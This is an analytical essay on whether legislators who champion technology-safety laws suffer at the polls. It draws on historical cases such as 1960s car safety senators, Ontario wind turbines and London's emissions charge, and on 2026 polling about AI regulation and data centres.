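Exempting smaller companies from a law leaves fewer people with a reason to complain. The heavier duties in Scott Wiener's California law, SB 53, apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small businesses don't have to comply with them, so few legislators will hear complaints from businesses in their own districts. But the companies still covered are the ones that can most easily pay for a super PAC to oppose those legislators.

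A party can also let members in safe seats take the lead. Wiener represented San Francisco in the state senate and Alex Bores represented part of Manhattan in the state assembly, so neither was likely to lose to a Republican. A sponsor loses that protection by running for a different office.

Most of these techniques protect the legislators who vote yes more than the champion, whose name is still on the bill. Champions even lose some protection by using them, because an opponent who wants to make an example of a supporter has fewer other good targets.

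### Overrated danger or successful avoidance

Voters rarely punish legislators for single votes, yet legislators worry about it. They may overrate the danger, or punishment may look rare because they avoid the votes that would provoke it. Chamber leaders can spare members a risky vote by not holding one. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to protect minors from certain harms. House leaders did not bring the bill to the floor before that Congress ended. Whatever the leaders' reasons, House members had no floor vote on it to defend, and researchers cannot estimate the electoral effect of such a vote.

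If only members in safe seats risk a yes vote, a real penalty will cause hardly any defeats. It should still lower those members' vote shares, but studies find no clear drop for most bills. Members of Congress also vote against what their districts want quite often, so they aren't avoiding unpopular votes in general. Avoidance remains a plausible explanation for the lack of defeats mainly if penalties are much larger in the districts whose members avoid voting yes, as the 2010 health care vote suggests they can be.

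The two explanations probably apply to different bills. On ordinary legislation, the Belgian estimates and the term-limit results suggest that voters notice far less than politicians suppose and that few legislators change their votes out of fear. On issues with an intense minority, senators change their votes near elections unless they plan to retire, which looks like a response to a real danger. Legislators can also keep overrating the risk because those who avoid a bill and win re-election never find out whether supporting it would have been harmless.

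To get better evidence, researchers could ask legislators before an election how many points a particular vote will lose them, then compare the answers with the estimated penalty. If members overrate the danger, their forecasts should be too high even in hostile districts. Researchers could also study votes that members could not avoid. House rules let a majority of members force a bill to the floor against their leaders' wishes. If punishment is rare because members avoid dangerous votes, these forced votes should be unusually damaging.

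The best way to measure how championing a bill affects a legislator's votes at the next election would be to assign authorship at random. Canada's House of Commons comes close, because it draws lots to decide which ordinary members may put their own bills forward for debate. Peter Loewen and three colleagues used this lottery in "A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success" (2014), and found that members of the governing party did better at the next election if they had won the right to propose a bill. But members choose what to propose, and most have little reason to choose a bill that a wealthy industry would fight. The result suggests that legislators are right to think that writing bills can win votes, but it can't show what happens when an industry spends millions of dollars against a bill's author.

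## What happened to earlier champions of technology safety

In the 1960s and early 1970s, a few members of Congress championed safety laws that car makers, drug companies or tobacco companies opposed. Most of them won their next election, some by a landslide. Politicians have often had more trouble with rules that people notice in daily life, such as a requirement that a car won't start until the driver buckles up. The electoral risk of regulating a technology may therefore depend on who feels the burden, but there are few cases and they aren't a random sample.

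### The senators behind the 1966 car safety law

Until the 1960s, American car makers largely decided how safe to make their cars. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, held 11 hearings that helped bring about the law. At one of them, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the head of General Motors apologised for the company's scheme to discredit Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book about unsafe cars. Warren Magnuson of Washington State took the bill through the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chaired, and Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin had campaigned for tyre standards. No member of either chamber voted against the final bill, so election opponents could not single out anyone for voting yes.

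The table shows how these senators did in general elections, along with three others who took on drug or tobacco companies.

| Champion | Industry | Election before | Next election | Last election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Ribicoff, Connecticut | Cars | 51% (1962) | 54% (1968) | Won with 64% (1974) |
| Gaylord Nelson, Wisconsin | Cars, drugs | 53% (1962) | 62% (1968) | Lost with 48% (1980) |
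| Warren Magnuson, Washington | Cars, tobacco, textiles | 52% (1962) | 64% (1968) | Lost with 46% (1980) |
| Estes Kefauver, Tennessee | Drugs | 70% (1954) | 72% (1960) | Died in office (1963) |
| Frank Moss, Utah | Tobacco | 57% (1964) | 56% (1970) | Lost with 45% (1976) |
| Maurine Neuberger, Oregon | Tobacco | 55% (1960) | Did not run (1966) | – |

The three car safety senators gained an average of about 8 points between 1962 and 1968, even though 1968 was a bad year for Democrats, who lost the presidency and five Senate seats. But all three had won narrowly in 1962, and politicians who have just had an unusually close race tend to do better in the next one. Ribicoff and Nelson also ran as incumbents in 1968 but not in 1962. The gains are therefore poor evidence that championing car safety won votes, though they make it unlikely that it lost many.

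Nelson's result is more impressive because the drug companies he had been investigating tried to unseat him, according to Witcover's March 1970 magazine article *The GOP Discovers the Consumer*. He kept his seat and ran 10% ahead of every other statewide candidate in Wisconsin, from either party. Nelson told Witcover that four or five Democratic colleagues had asked him for campaign material on consumer issues in 1964, and about fifty in 1968. Other politicians had clearly decided that the issue was an asset, whatever its actual effect on votes.

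Nelson lost in 1980 by less than two points, 14 years after the car safety law passed. That one defeat is weak evidence of the law's electoral effect. Nine Democratic senators lost general elections that year, when Ronald Reagan won the presidency, and most of them had no particular connection with consumer safety. By then business had also organised a strong campaign against federal regulation, so Nelson's record may have helped him less than it did in 1968.

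### Two early advocates who lost their seats

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, worked on car safety in the House years before the Senate took it up. He chaired two subcommittees on safety and sponsored bills on seat belts, refrigerators and hazardous household substances. According to a résumé in the University of Alabama archives (2024), Nader gave Roberts much of the credit for progress on car safety. In November 1964, two years before the main car safety law passed, Roberts lost his seat to a Republican, Arthur Andrews.

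Car safety was almost certainly not the reason Roberts lost. In 1964, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, won about 70% of the vote in Alabama after opposing that year's Civil Rights Act. The state's congressional delegation had been entirely Democratic, according to Atmore Advance's *State shifted parties almost 50 years ago*, but Republicans took five of its eight House seats and beat three sitting Democrats. Roberts had also voted against civil rights laws, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Kenneth Roberts*, but he still lost as voters rejected his party.

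James Mackay of Georgia, who introduced an early car safety bill in the House, narrowly lost re-election in November 1966, two months after the federal car safety law took effect. He belongs in any count of champions who lost, but his vote for the Voting Rights Act of 1965 was a much more obvious problem in Georgia. The collapse of the Democratic Party among white Southerners better explains his defeat.

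### How Magnuson turned safety into votes

Magnuson's career is the best evidence that a politician can benefit from championing safety, and that evidence begins with his near-defeat in 1962. He had won 61% of the vote in 1956 and expected to win comfortably again, but he beat Richard Christensen, a little-known Lutheran minister, by only 52.1% to 47.3%, or about 45,000 votes.

An aide, Warren Featherstone Reid, described the campaign to a Senate historian in Reid and Ritchie's *Interview #2* (1981). The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, spent $197,000 (roughly $2 million today) trying to defeat Magnuson because he supported public health insurance. Texas oil money also went to Christensen because Magnuson had opposed a tax break for oil producers. So Magnuson already knew what organised opponents could do, although their complaints were not about product safety.

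Reid also remembered some very bad luck, when police arrested a drunk congressman named Don Magnuson and a Seattle radio station spent part of a day reporting that it was Senator Magnuson. The senator refused to debate, so Christensen appeared on television next to an empty rocking chair that moved whenever he mentioned the senator's positions. Democrats were also weak in the state that year. Senator Magnuson won over 150,000 more votes than his party's House candidates combined, which makes his narrow win look more like a personal success than a rejection.

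After the election, his committee hired younger, more activist staff. Jerry Grinstein became its staff director in 1963. Michael Pertschuk, who had worked on smoking for Maurine Neuberger, joined in 1964 to run a new consumer subcommittee. Over the next few years the committee produced laws on cigarette labels, car safety and flammable clothing.

The clothing law shows why this work was so attractive. In early 1967 a Seattle paediatrician told Magnuson about the burned children he was treating and asked why the government couldn't require flame-resistant sleepwear. Magnuson introduced a bill within weeks. Pertschuk (1981) recalled in *The Rise and Pause of the Consumer Movement* that cotton industry lobbyists warned that "blood would run in the halls of Congress" before the bill passed. The Senate passed it by voice vote that July, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it in December. Newspapers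 praised Magnuson as a hero. According to Pertschuk, the committee's consumer laws succeeded without lobbies, grassroots organisations or campaign contributions behind them.

In 1968 Magnuson won by 64.4% to 35.3%, raising his share of the vote by 12 points from the previous election. Most of that gain was a recovery to his 1956 share, which he beat by about 3 points, so it should not all be credited to the consumer programme. His opponent was a state senator, and Magnuson had also spent years bringing federal money to Washington State for dams and other public works.

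The campaign had other strengths too. George Lois made its television advertising, including a spot in which an announcer remarked on Magnuson's age and weight, then asked what he could still offer voters. Magnuson tapped his head in reply. Lois claims that the spot turned a certain loser into a landslide winner overnight, though he has reason to exaggerate the effect of his own work.

Historians also disagree about why Magnuson took up consumer protection. The usual explanation is that the 1962 scare and his new staff changed him from a friend of business into a consumer champion. McMannon (1994), in *Warren G. Magnuson and consumer protection*, sees much less change, arguing that Magnuson had always tried to raise his constituents' standard of living. Reid similarly described the staff changes as partly accidental, because one senior aide left for better pay and another died of a heart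 attack. Either way, consumer protection gave Magnuson something popular to campaign on, and there is no sign it hurt him.

Magnuson won again with 60.7% of the vote in 1974, but in 1980 he got 45.8% and lost to Slade Gorton. He was 75 by then and had been in Congress since 1937. Gorton had also been a consumer protection activist as the state's attorney general, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Slade Gorton*, so voters who chose him were not obviously rejecting consumer protection.

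### Drugs and cigarettes

Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began Senate hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, less than a year before he was up for re-election. His opponent in the 1960 Democratic primary attacked him mainly for being too liberal on civil rights. Kefauver won the primary by nearly two to one, then took 72% of the vote in the general election while Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, carried Tennessee.

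Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate drugs more strictly was in trouble until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Kefauver died in August 1963 without facing voters again, so his 1960 election victories show only that he could investigate the drug industry and still win.

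Maurine Neuberger of Oregon was one of the first senators to campaign against smoking. Her decision not to run again in 1966 may have had little to do with that campaign. Mark Hatfield, Oregon's popular Republican governor, ran for her seat and won it, and the prospect of facing him would have discouraged most incumbents.

Frank Moss of Utah led the effort to ban cigarette advertising from television and radio, which became law in April 1970. That November he won 56% of the vote, about a point less than in 1964. Utah was an especially favorable state for this cause because most people there belonged to the Mormon church, which tells its members not to smoke. Moss lost to Orrin Hatch in 1976, when the Republican candidate for president won 62% in Utah. Hatch argued that Moss had been in Washington too long.

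None of these three senators came from a state where the industry they challenged employed many people. Magnuson's state had no large car factories either, while the committee members who defended tobacco and cotton tended to represent places that produced them. Even if a law puts all its costs on companies, a senator whose constituents work for those companies will see it differently, so the senators willing to lead on safety were probably those who risked the least politically.

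### The car that would not start

The federal car safety agency created after the 1966 law wanted manufacturers to install air bags or other devices that protect people automatically. When these were delayed, the agency required all 1974 model-year cars to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened one during the trip.

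The interlock increased belt use, at least at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) summarises a study of six urban areas in which 59% of drivers in cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in the previous year's cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But drivers could not even idle the engine without fastening a belt. The interlock annoyed them every time they drove, and many disconnected it.

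Congress received many angry letters. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, led the effort. Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977) reported that some congressional staff believed the Ford Motor Company had written his amendment, although the letters suggest that members needed little persuading. President Gerald Ford signed the ban into law on 27 October, just over 14 months after the rule took effect.

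No member of Congress is known to have lost a seat over the interlock. An agency had issued the rule, so members had no roll-call vote in favour of it on their records. Before the November election, they also had a chance to vote against it, through a bill that banned the requirement. Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) lists Magnuson and Nelson, two of the main champions of car safety, among the bill's sponsors. They had good reasons to accept the ban, because the bill also strengthened recalls of defective cars and required safety standards for school buses. Both won re-election nine days after Ford signed it, each with more than 60% of the vote.

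Wyman gained little from leading the revolt against the interlock. He ran for the Senate that November and led by two votes in the final official count. The Senate could not agree on who had won, and he lost a new election in 1975. His defeat suggests that killing an unpopular rule may bring a politician very little electoral benefit, but it doesn't show that voters wanted the interlock back, because Watergate had badly hurt Republicans in those years.

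The law left cars with a light and a chime that lasted a few seconds. A later test on rental cars found that 13.1% of drivers with this system wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The champions avoided electoral harm by giving up a measure that had roughly doubled belt use.

Opposition to the interlock did not extend to car safety in general. In a 1978 survey also reported by the Transportation Research Board, Americans preferred automatic protection in new cars to measures that forced people to wear belts, by about two to one. Time estimated that air bags would cost perhaps $200 a car even in mass production, but buyers would have paid that once, as a small part of the car's price, whereas they had to deal with the interlock every time they started the car.

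### Wind turbines in Ontario

Voters punished a government much more clearly in Ontario, Canada, where the ruling Liberal Party passed the Green Energy Act in 2009. The law offered companies long contracts to sell renewable electricity at a guaranteed price and took away local councils' power to block wind farms. Renewable energy is not a safety technology, but the policy raises the same political problem, because almost everyone benefits while a few people have a turbine near their house.

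In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, a 2015 thesis published as a journal article the following year, Stokes measured how wind turbines affected Ontario's 2011 provincial election. Such effects are usually hard to measure because governments may put unwanted projects in places that already vote against them. In Ontario, companies chose the sites, mostly for strong winds and willing landowners, and communities could not refuse. Stokes argued that turbine locations were therefore close to random with respect to politics.

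She studied 6,186 precincts, small voting areas with about 350 voters each, in the 26 districts where companies had proposed or built wind farms. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. Her main model was:

V = g + t + βD + e

- V is the Liberals' share of the vote in one precinct at one election.
- g is a constant for that precinct, which captures how Liberal it usually is.
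- t is a constant for that election, which captures changes affecting every precinct.
- D is 1 if the precinct has a turbine and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the effect of the turbine on the vote.
- e is everything else.

For example, if the Liberals' vote share fell from 45% to 30% in precincts with turbines and from 45% to 35% elsewhere, the model would attribute 5 of the 15 lost points to the turbines. This assumes that the party's share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without turbines. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where companies would propose turbines, then estimated the effect on votes using only the variation in turbine locations that wind strength predicted.

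Both methods produced similar estimates. The Liberals lost roughly 4 to 8 points where companies had proposed turbines, and 7 to 10 points where turbines were already operating. The effect extended about 3 kilometres. Most of it came from existing voters switching parties rather than new voters turning out. Voters in the same precincts hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no responsibility for the policy, so they seem to have known whom to blame.

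However, Stokes estimated the total loss at only about 6,050 votes, an average of 233 in each of the 26 districts. The Liberals ended up one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines for many of their rural losses. A few hundred votes could have decided one very close district, but not ten. The estimate assumes that turbines did not affect the votes of people who lived further away, so it might be too low if turbines angered them too.

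A 2010 poll found that 90% of people in Ontario supported wind energy in their region, but the policy seems to have won the Liberals few votes. Supporters had no turbine to remind them of the policy, and the climate benefits were global and mostly in the future. Opponents lived close together and had more than 50 local groups, so they could affect the results in particular seats. But Stokes's design could not directly detect a small gain across the province, because the model would have counted any one-point gain from the policy that occurred everywhere as part of the general change between elections.

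After the election, the Liberal government largely stopped approving new wind farms, then won back its majority in 2014. That looks rather like the American retreat over the interlock, although the Liberals had a new leader by then.

In the United States, by contrast, Democrats, the party more associated with renewable energy, gained about 1.7 percentage points of the vote for every 100 megawatts of wind turbines built, while incumbents on average neither gained nor lost. Rent paid to landowners, local tax revenue and the power many American communities have to refuse a project may help explain this. Unpopular infrastructure evidently doesn't always turn nearby residents against the politicians responsible, particularly if the residents are paid or consulted.

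### London's charge on older vehicles

London charges drivers £12.50 a day to use vehicles that fail the emission standards of its Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ). In 2023 the city's Labour mayor, Sadiq Khan, was preparing to extend the zone to all of London from 29 August. On 20 July, the outer London constituency of Uxbridge and South Ruislip held a by-election, a special election to fill its vacant seat in Parliament.

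Steve Tuckwell, the Conservative candidate, campaigned against the charge and won by 495 votes, with 45.2% to Labour's 43.6%. Labour's share had risen 5.9 points since the previous election, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Uxbridge and South Ruislip*. Labour needed a swing of 7.6 points and got 6.7, according to ITV's *Uxbridge by-election* (2023). The margin was so small that many factors could have decided the result, including the 893 votes for the Green candidate.

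Labour should have won easily, though. National polls implied a swing of about 15 points, and the party achieved nearly 24 in Selby and Ainsty, a Yorkshire seat that voted on the same day. Tony Travers of the London School of Economics told The Independent that the charge seemed to have stopped around 10 points of the vote from swinging. He made this quick judgement the morning after, and attributed everything unusual about Uxbridge to the charge. Labour won the seat by only 587 votes in its national landslide a year later, so Uxbridge may be harder for Labour than the polls implied.

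The Labour candidate, Danny Beales, had not introduced the charge and had called for a delay. If it lost him the seat, he lost because of a decision by another politician in his party. The New Statesman (2023) pointed out that Boris Johnson, the previous Conservative MP for Uxbridge, had introduced the original zone as mayor. Most voters still seem to have held the current mayor's party responsible.

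Khan himself faced voters in May 2024. His Conservative opponent, Susan Hall, promised to remove the charge from outer London, but Khan beat her by 43.8% to 32.7%. His share was about 4 points above his first-round share in 2021. The Conservatives were very unpopular nationally, which must have helped, so the result doesn't prove that the charge did him no electoral harm. ECIU, a group that supports climate policy, said in its comment *Sadiq Khan wins third term as London mayor* that likely voters ranked the charge ninth among the issues.

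A broader analysis, *The political effects of London's Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025), used three sets of elections to compare areas before and after two expansions of the zone. It found fairly small and inconsistent effects on Labour. Separate survey data on people whose cars failed the standards showed no clear change in party support after an expansion was announced in 2017. Uxbridge may therefore have been an exception, or voters' anger may have been short-lived.

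The timing makes the second explanation plausible. In July 2023 many drivers were worried about a charge they had never paid. But 90% of the cars seen in outer London on an average day already met the standards, according to the Mayor of London's *Ultra Low Emission Zone expands London-wide in a landmark moment*. By the time Khan ran again, most drivers had found out they didn't have to pay. A by-election also lets angry voters protest without changing the government.

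### Firms, users and neighbours

These cases offer some support for the idea that it is safer to impose burdens on firms than on users or neighbours. The best comparison is between the interlock and the other car standards, because the same agency regulated the same products at about the same time. Manufacturers had to strengthen door locks and redesign steering columns, and drivers hardly noticed. But when the agency tried to change drivers' behaviour with the interlock, Congress stopped it within 15 months. The Ontario study is also good evidence, since it shows that people who live close to the source of a burden can vote differently from otherwise similar people a few kilometres away.

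The champions' electoral records are much weaker evidence. Five senators in the table won their next election, but incumbents usually do. If each had an 85% chance of winning, all five would win about 44% of the time. If championing safety had cut each senator's chance to 75%, all five would still win about 24% of the time, so their victories don't rule out a fairly serious electoral penalty.

People tend to remember the champions whose laws passed. A senator whose safety bill failed and who then lost re-election is unlikely to appear in a history of consumer protection. Thalidomide and General Motors' treatment of Nader gave the successful champions public sympathy that most legislators never get. These champions also ran before super PACs existed. Even adjusted for inflation, the doctors' lobby spent much less against Magnuson across a whole state than Leading the Future spent against Alex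 Bores in one House primary.

The division between firms and users is also imprecise, because firms pass costs on to their customers and a firm's workers may live in the champion's district. Voters' reactions seem to depend on whether they notice the cost and know whom to blame, which is close to what Arnold meant by traceability. The Ontario and London policies were also environmental measures, so voters may have judged them differently from a rule meant to protect the person paying for it.

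Some rules did little harm to the politicians who championed them, even though users plainly felt the rules' effects. In 1984, American states began to fine people for not wearing seat belts. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' laws by referendum in 1986, but by 1992 such laws covered 93% of the population. Legislators who supported belt laws had a rich ally in the car industry, which had lobbied hard for them, partly because it hoped to avoid a requirement to install air bags.

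Ribicoff is an even clearer exception. As governor of Connecticut in December 1955, a decade before his Senate hearings, he announced that the state would suspend the licence of anyone convicted of speeding. Thousands of drivers lost their licences, and they could easily tell that Ribicoff was responsible because he had made the crackdown his personal cause. Traffic deaths fell from 324 to 284 the following year, and he took the credit. He had first won the governorship by about 3,000 votes, and in 1958 he was re-elected with 62% of the vote.

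## What voters think of AI regulation and how much it moves their votes

Most Americans, including most Republicans, want the government to regulate AI more than it does. A politician who champions AI safety rules is therefore not taking an unpopular position, at least for now. But hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of AI, so the position probably wins few votes.

### Support for regulation

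In a September 2026 SSRS poll of 1,206 adults for CNN, 71% thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI (김, 2026, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

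Most of these questions are about regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release, which is closer to an AI safety law. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% were in favour. The institute had an interest in a high number, but its result is close to CNN's. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds also strongly favoured a government-designed safety test.

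Support tends to be lower when pollsters mention a drawback. People have little reason to oppose independent safety standards if the question doesn't mention one. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, respondents preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks to minimal regulation to promote innovation, by 59% to 25%. The polls differ in too many ways for wording to explain the whole gap between 86% and 59%, but the Rutgers figure is probably the better guide to opinion after a campaign in which both sides advertised.

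The table shows the answers by party, along with a question about jobs that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked early in 2026.

| Opinion | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (CNN) | 71% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release (AI Policy Institute) | 68% | 76% | – | 64% |
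| Worried about losing their job or working hours to AI (Annenberg, employed people only) | 41% | 50% | 41% | 32% |

A Republican champion of AI safety would therefore have most of the party's voters on their side, even in a primary. Republican opinion may be less settled, though. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, and voters often adopt the positions of politicians they like. But Trump may not be very persuasive on this subject. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

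### Four different worries

People who want more regulation want it for different reasons. Many worry about catastrophe. In the CNN poll, 88% were concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence and 12% were excited. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no neutral option. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

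CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

About eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a priority, the same share as for keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country, 65% expected fewer and 18% expected more. But a law that makes developers disclose their safety measures does nothing for a truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. A politician who champions such a law can't count on the driver's vote just because the driver is worried about AI.

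Politicians seem to regard children's safety as the easiest part of technology regulation to support. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act and the House passed the Take It Down Act, each almost unanimously. These votes are evidence of what legislators expect voters to think, but such expectations can be wrong, as politicians' errors about gun control show. Support for protecting children also may not extend to rules about the most capable AI models.

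Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, worry people for more local reasons. The parties in Congress also disagree about them more than about other AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

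Many voters oppose having a data centre nearby, but the share varies with how pollsters ask. Annenberg found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. A May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek found seven in ten opposed. In October CNBC found 63% opposed and 13% in favour, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Some of the increase since Annenberg's survey may reflect a real change in opinion, because the issue received much more attention over the summer.

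### How many votes AI moved

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters gave that answer about government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also put the share for AI and data centres at over half. American networks have shared an exit poll at past elections, so this may be the same survey and not independent confirmation.

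Other pollsters got far smaller numbers when they asked people to choose one issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, cites two such polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes a third, NBC's October poll. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described a fourth, by his firm Cygnal, in a Newsweek webinar that Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

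| Poll | What people answered | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, September | Whether the issue would be very important in the midterms (registered voters) | 64% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
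| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |

Asking voters whether an issue mattered overstates its effect on their votes because they can say yes to as many issues as they like. The question also brings up a subject they may not have been thinking about. An issue can also matter to someone without changing their vote. A loyal Democrat who dislikes data centres can honestly call them a major factor but would have voted Democratic anyway. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

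The one-issue questions, by contrast, understate AI's effect on votes. They miss people for whom AI was the fifth most important issue but still enough to settle a close decision. They also treat anger about electricity bills as a cost-of-living concern, even if the voter blames data centres. The true effect must lie between the two sets of numbers, probably much closer to the lower set.

The day after the election, Transformer's editor similarly judged that AI had played a role but had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). This is one journalist's reading of the polls, but it deserves some weight because Transformer covers AI politics closely and would have a bigger story if AI had decided the election.

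A small effect can be enough to decide an election if the few people who care are willing to change sides. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety group Public First, made this argument in response to industry-backed groups that said AI wouldn't shift votes. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet voters committed to them can swing elections.

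A rough calculation shows what such voters might be worth. Suppose that 3% of people vote on AI alone, that four in five of them want stricter rules, and that half of each group would otherwise have voted the other way. A champion's gain in vote share is:

3 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 points

In an even race with the usual 4-point error, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. If only 0.5% of people vote on AI alone, the gain is 0.15 points, which hardly matters. Either gain requires that the candidates disagree about AI, which they often don't, and that voters know about the disagreement.

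The committed voters on this issue seem to favour regulation, unlike on guns, where they tend to oppose it. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. No comparable group of ordinary voters seems to be angry about AI safety laws. Politicians who champion these laws mostly need to fear opposition from donors.

### Weaker evidence from the campaign

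Democratic campaigns behaved as if talking about AI won votes. The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its public messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising. Much of this had little to do with AI safety, such as the committee's attacks on Republicans for backing tax breaks for data centre developers. But one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

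These choices show what campaign staff believed, but staff didn't all agree. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were performing poorly. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the message couldn't set Democrats apart because their opponents had turned against data centres too. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message, or it may simply not have worked. The comparison can't show which explanation is right.

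Newsweek argues the opposite, noting that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters. But if a similar share of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, being one made no difference. The first 15 are also an incomplete sample, because many more Republican-held seats eventually changed hands.

Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). People who have just voted for a party tend to prefer it on most subjects, so in a Democratic landslide this lead may be more a result of how people voted than a cause.

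### Testing a candidate's position directly

A survey experiment would give better evidence. Researchers would show people pairs of imaginary candidates and randomly vary each candidate's party, background and position on AI. The other details would balance out on average, so the difference in support between candidates who favour AI safety rules and those who don't would be the effect of the position. The experiment would have to include party labels, since party is usually what outweighs an issue.

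Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, would prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI. Advocates sometimes cite this figure, which comes from a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that asked people directly what they would prefer, not from an experiment. It is good evidence that the position isn't widely unpopular, but it doesn't show that a Republican who gives this answer would vote for a Democrat to get AI regulation.

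Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's estimate that agreement on an issue is worth about 20 points offers a rough upper limit. If 70% of a district wants an AI safety law and 30% doesn't, a champion gains:

0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 20 = 8

That is a gain of 8 points in margin, or 4 points in vote share. The estimate assumes that every voter knows where the candidates stand, that the opponent takes the other side, and that people care about AI safety as much as about the most prominent bills in Congress. If only a quarter of voters learn that the candidates disagree, the gain falls to 1 point of vote share, and the salience polls suggest that even that is too high.

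### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have affected data centres and other developments. Reason counts two industry victories instead of one.

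Ohio held 21 of the votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut and Defiance were among the places that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and Urbana banned all data centres. Residents worried about water, electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) mentions pollution.

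None of these complaints is about what the AI models might do, and a law on testing the models for safety would not address them. They resemble the objections of Ontario residents who lived near wind turbines.

Voters also give up little when they reject a data centre, but they may give up more under national regulation. The people of Piqua can ban data centres and go on using AI, because companies will run it from buildings elsewhere. The 41 places were not a random sample of the country either, because measures reach the ballot mainly where somebody has proposed a project or organised against one.

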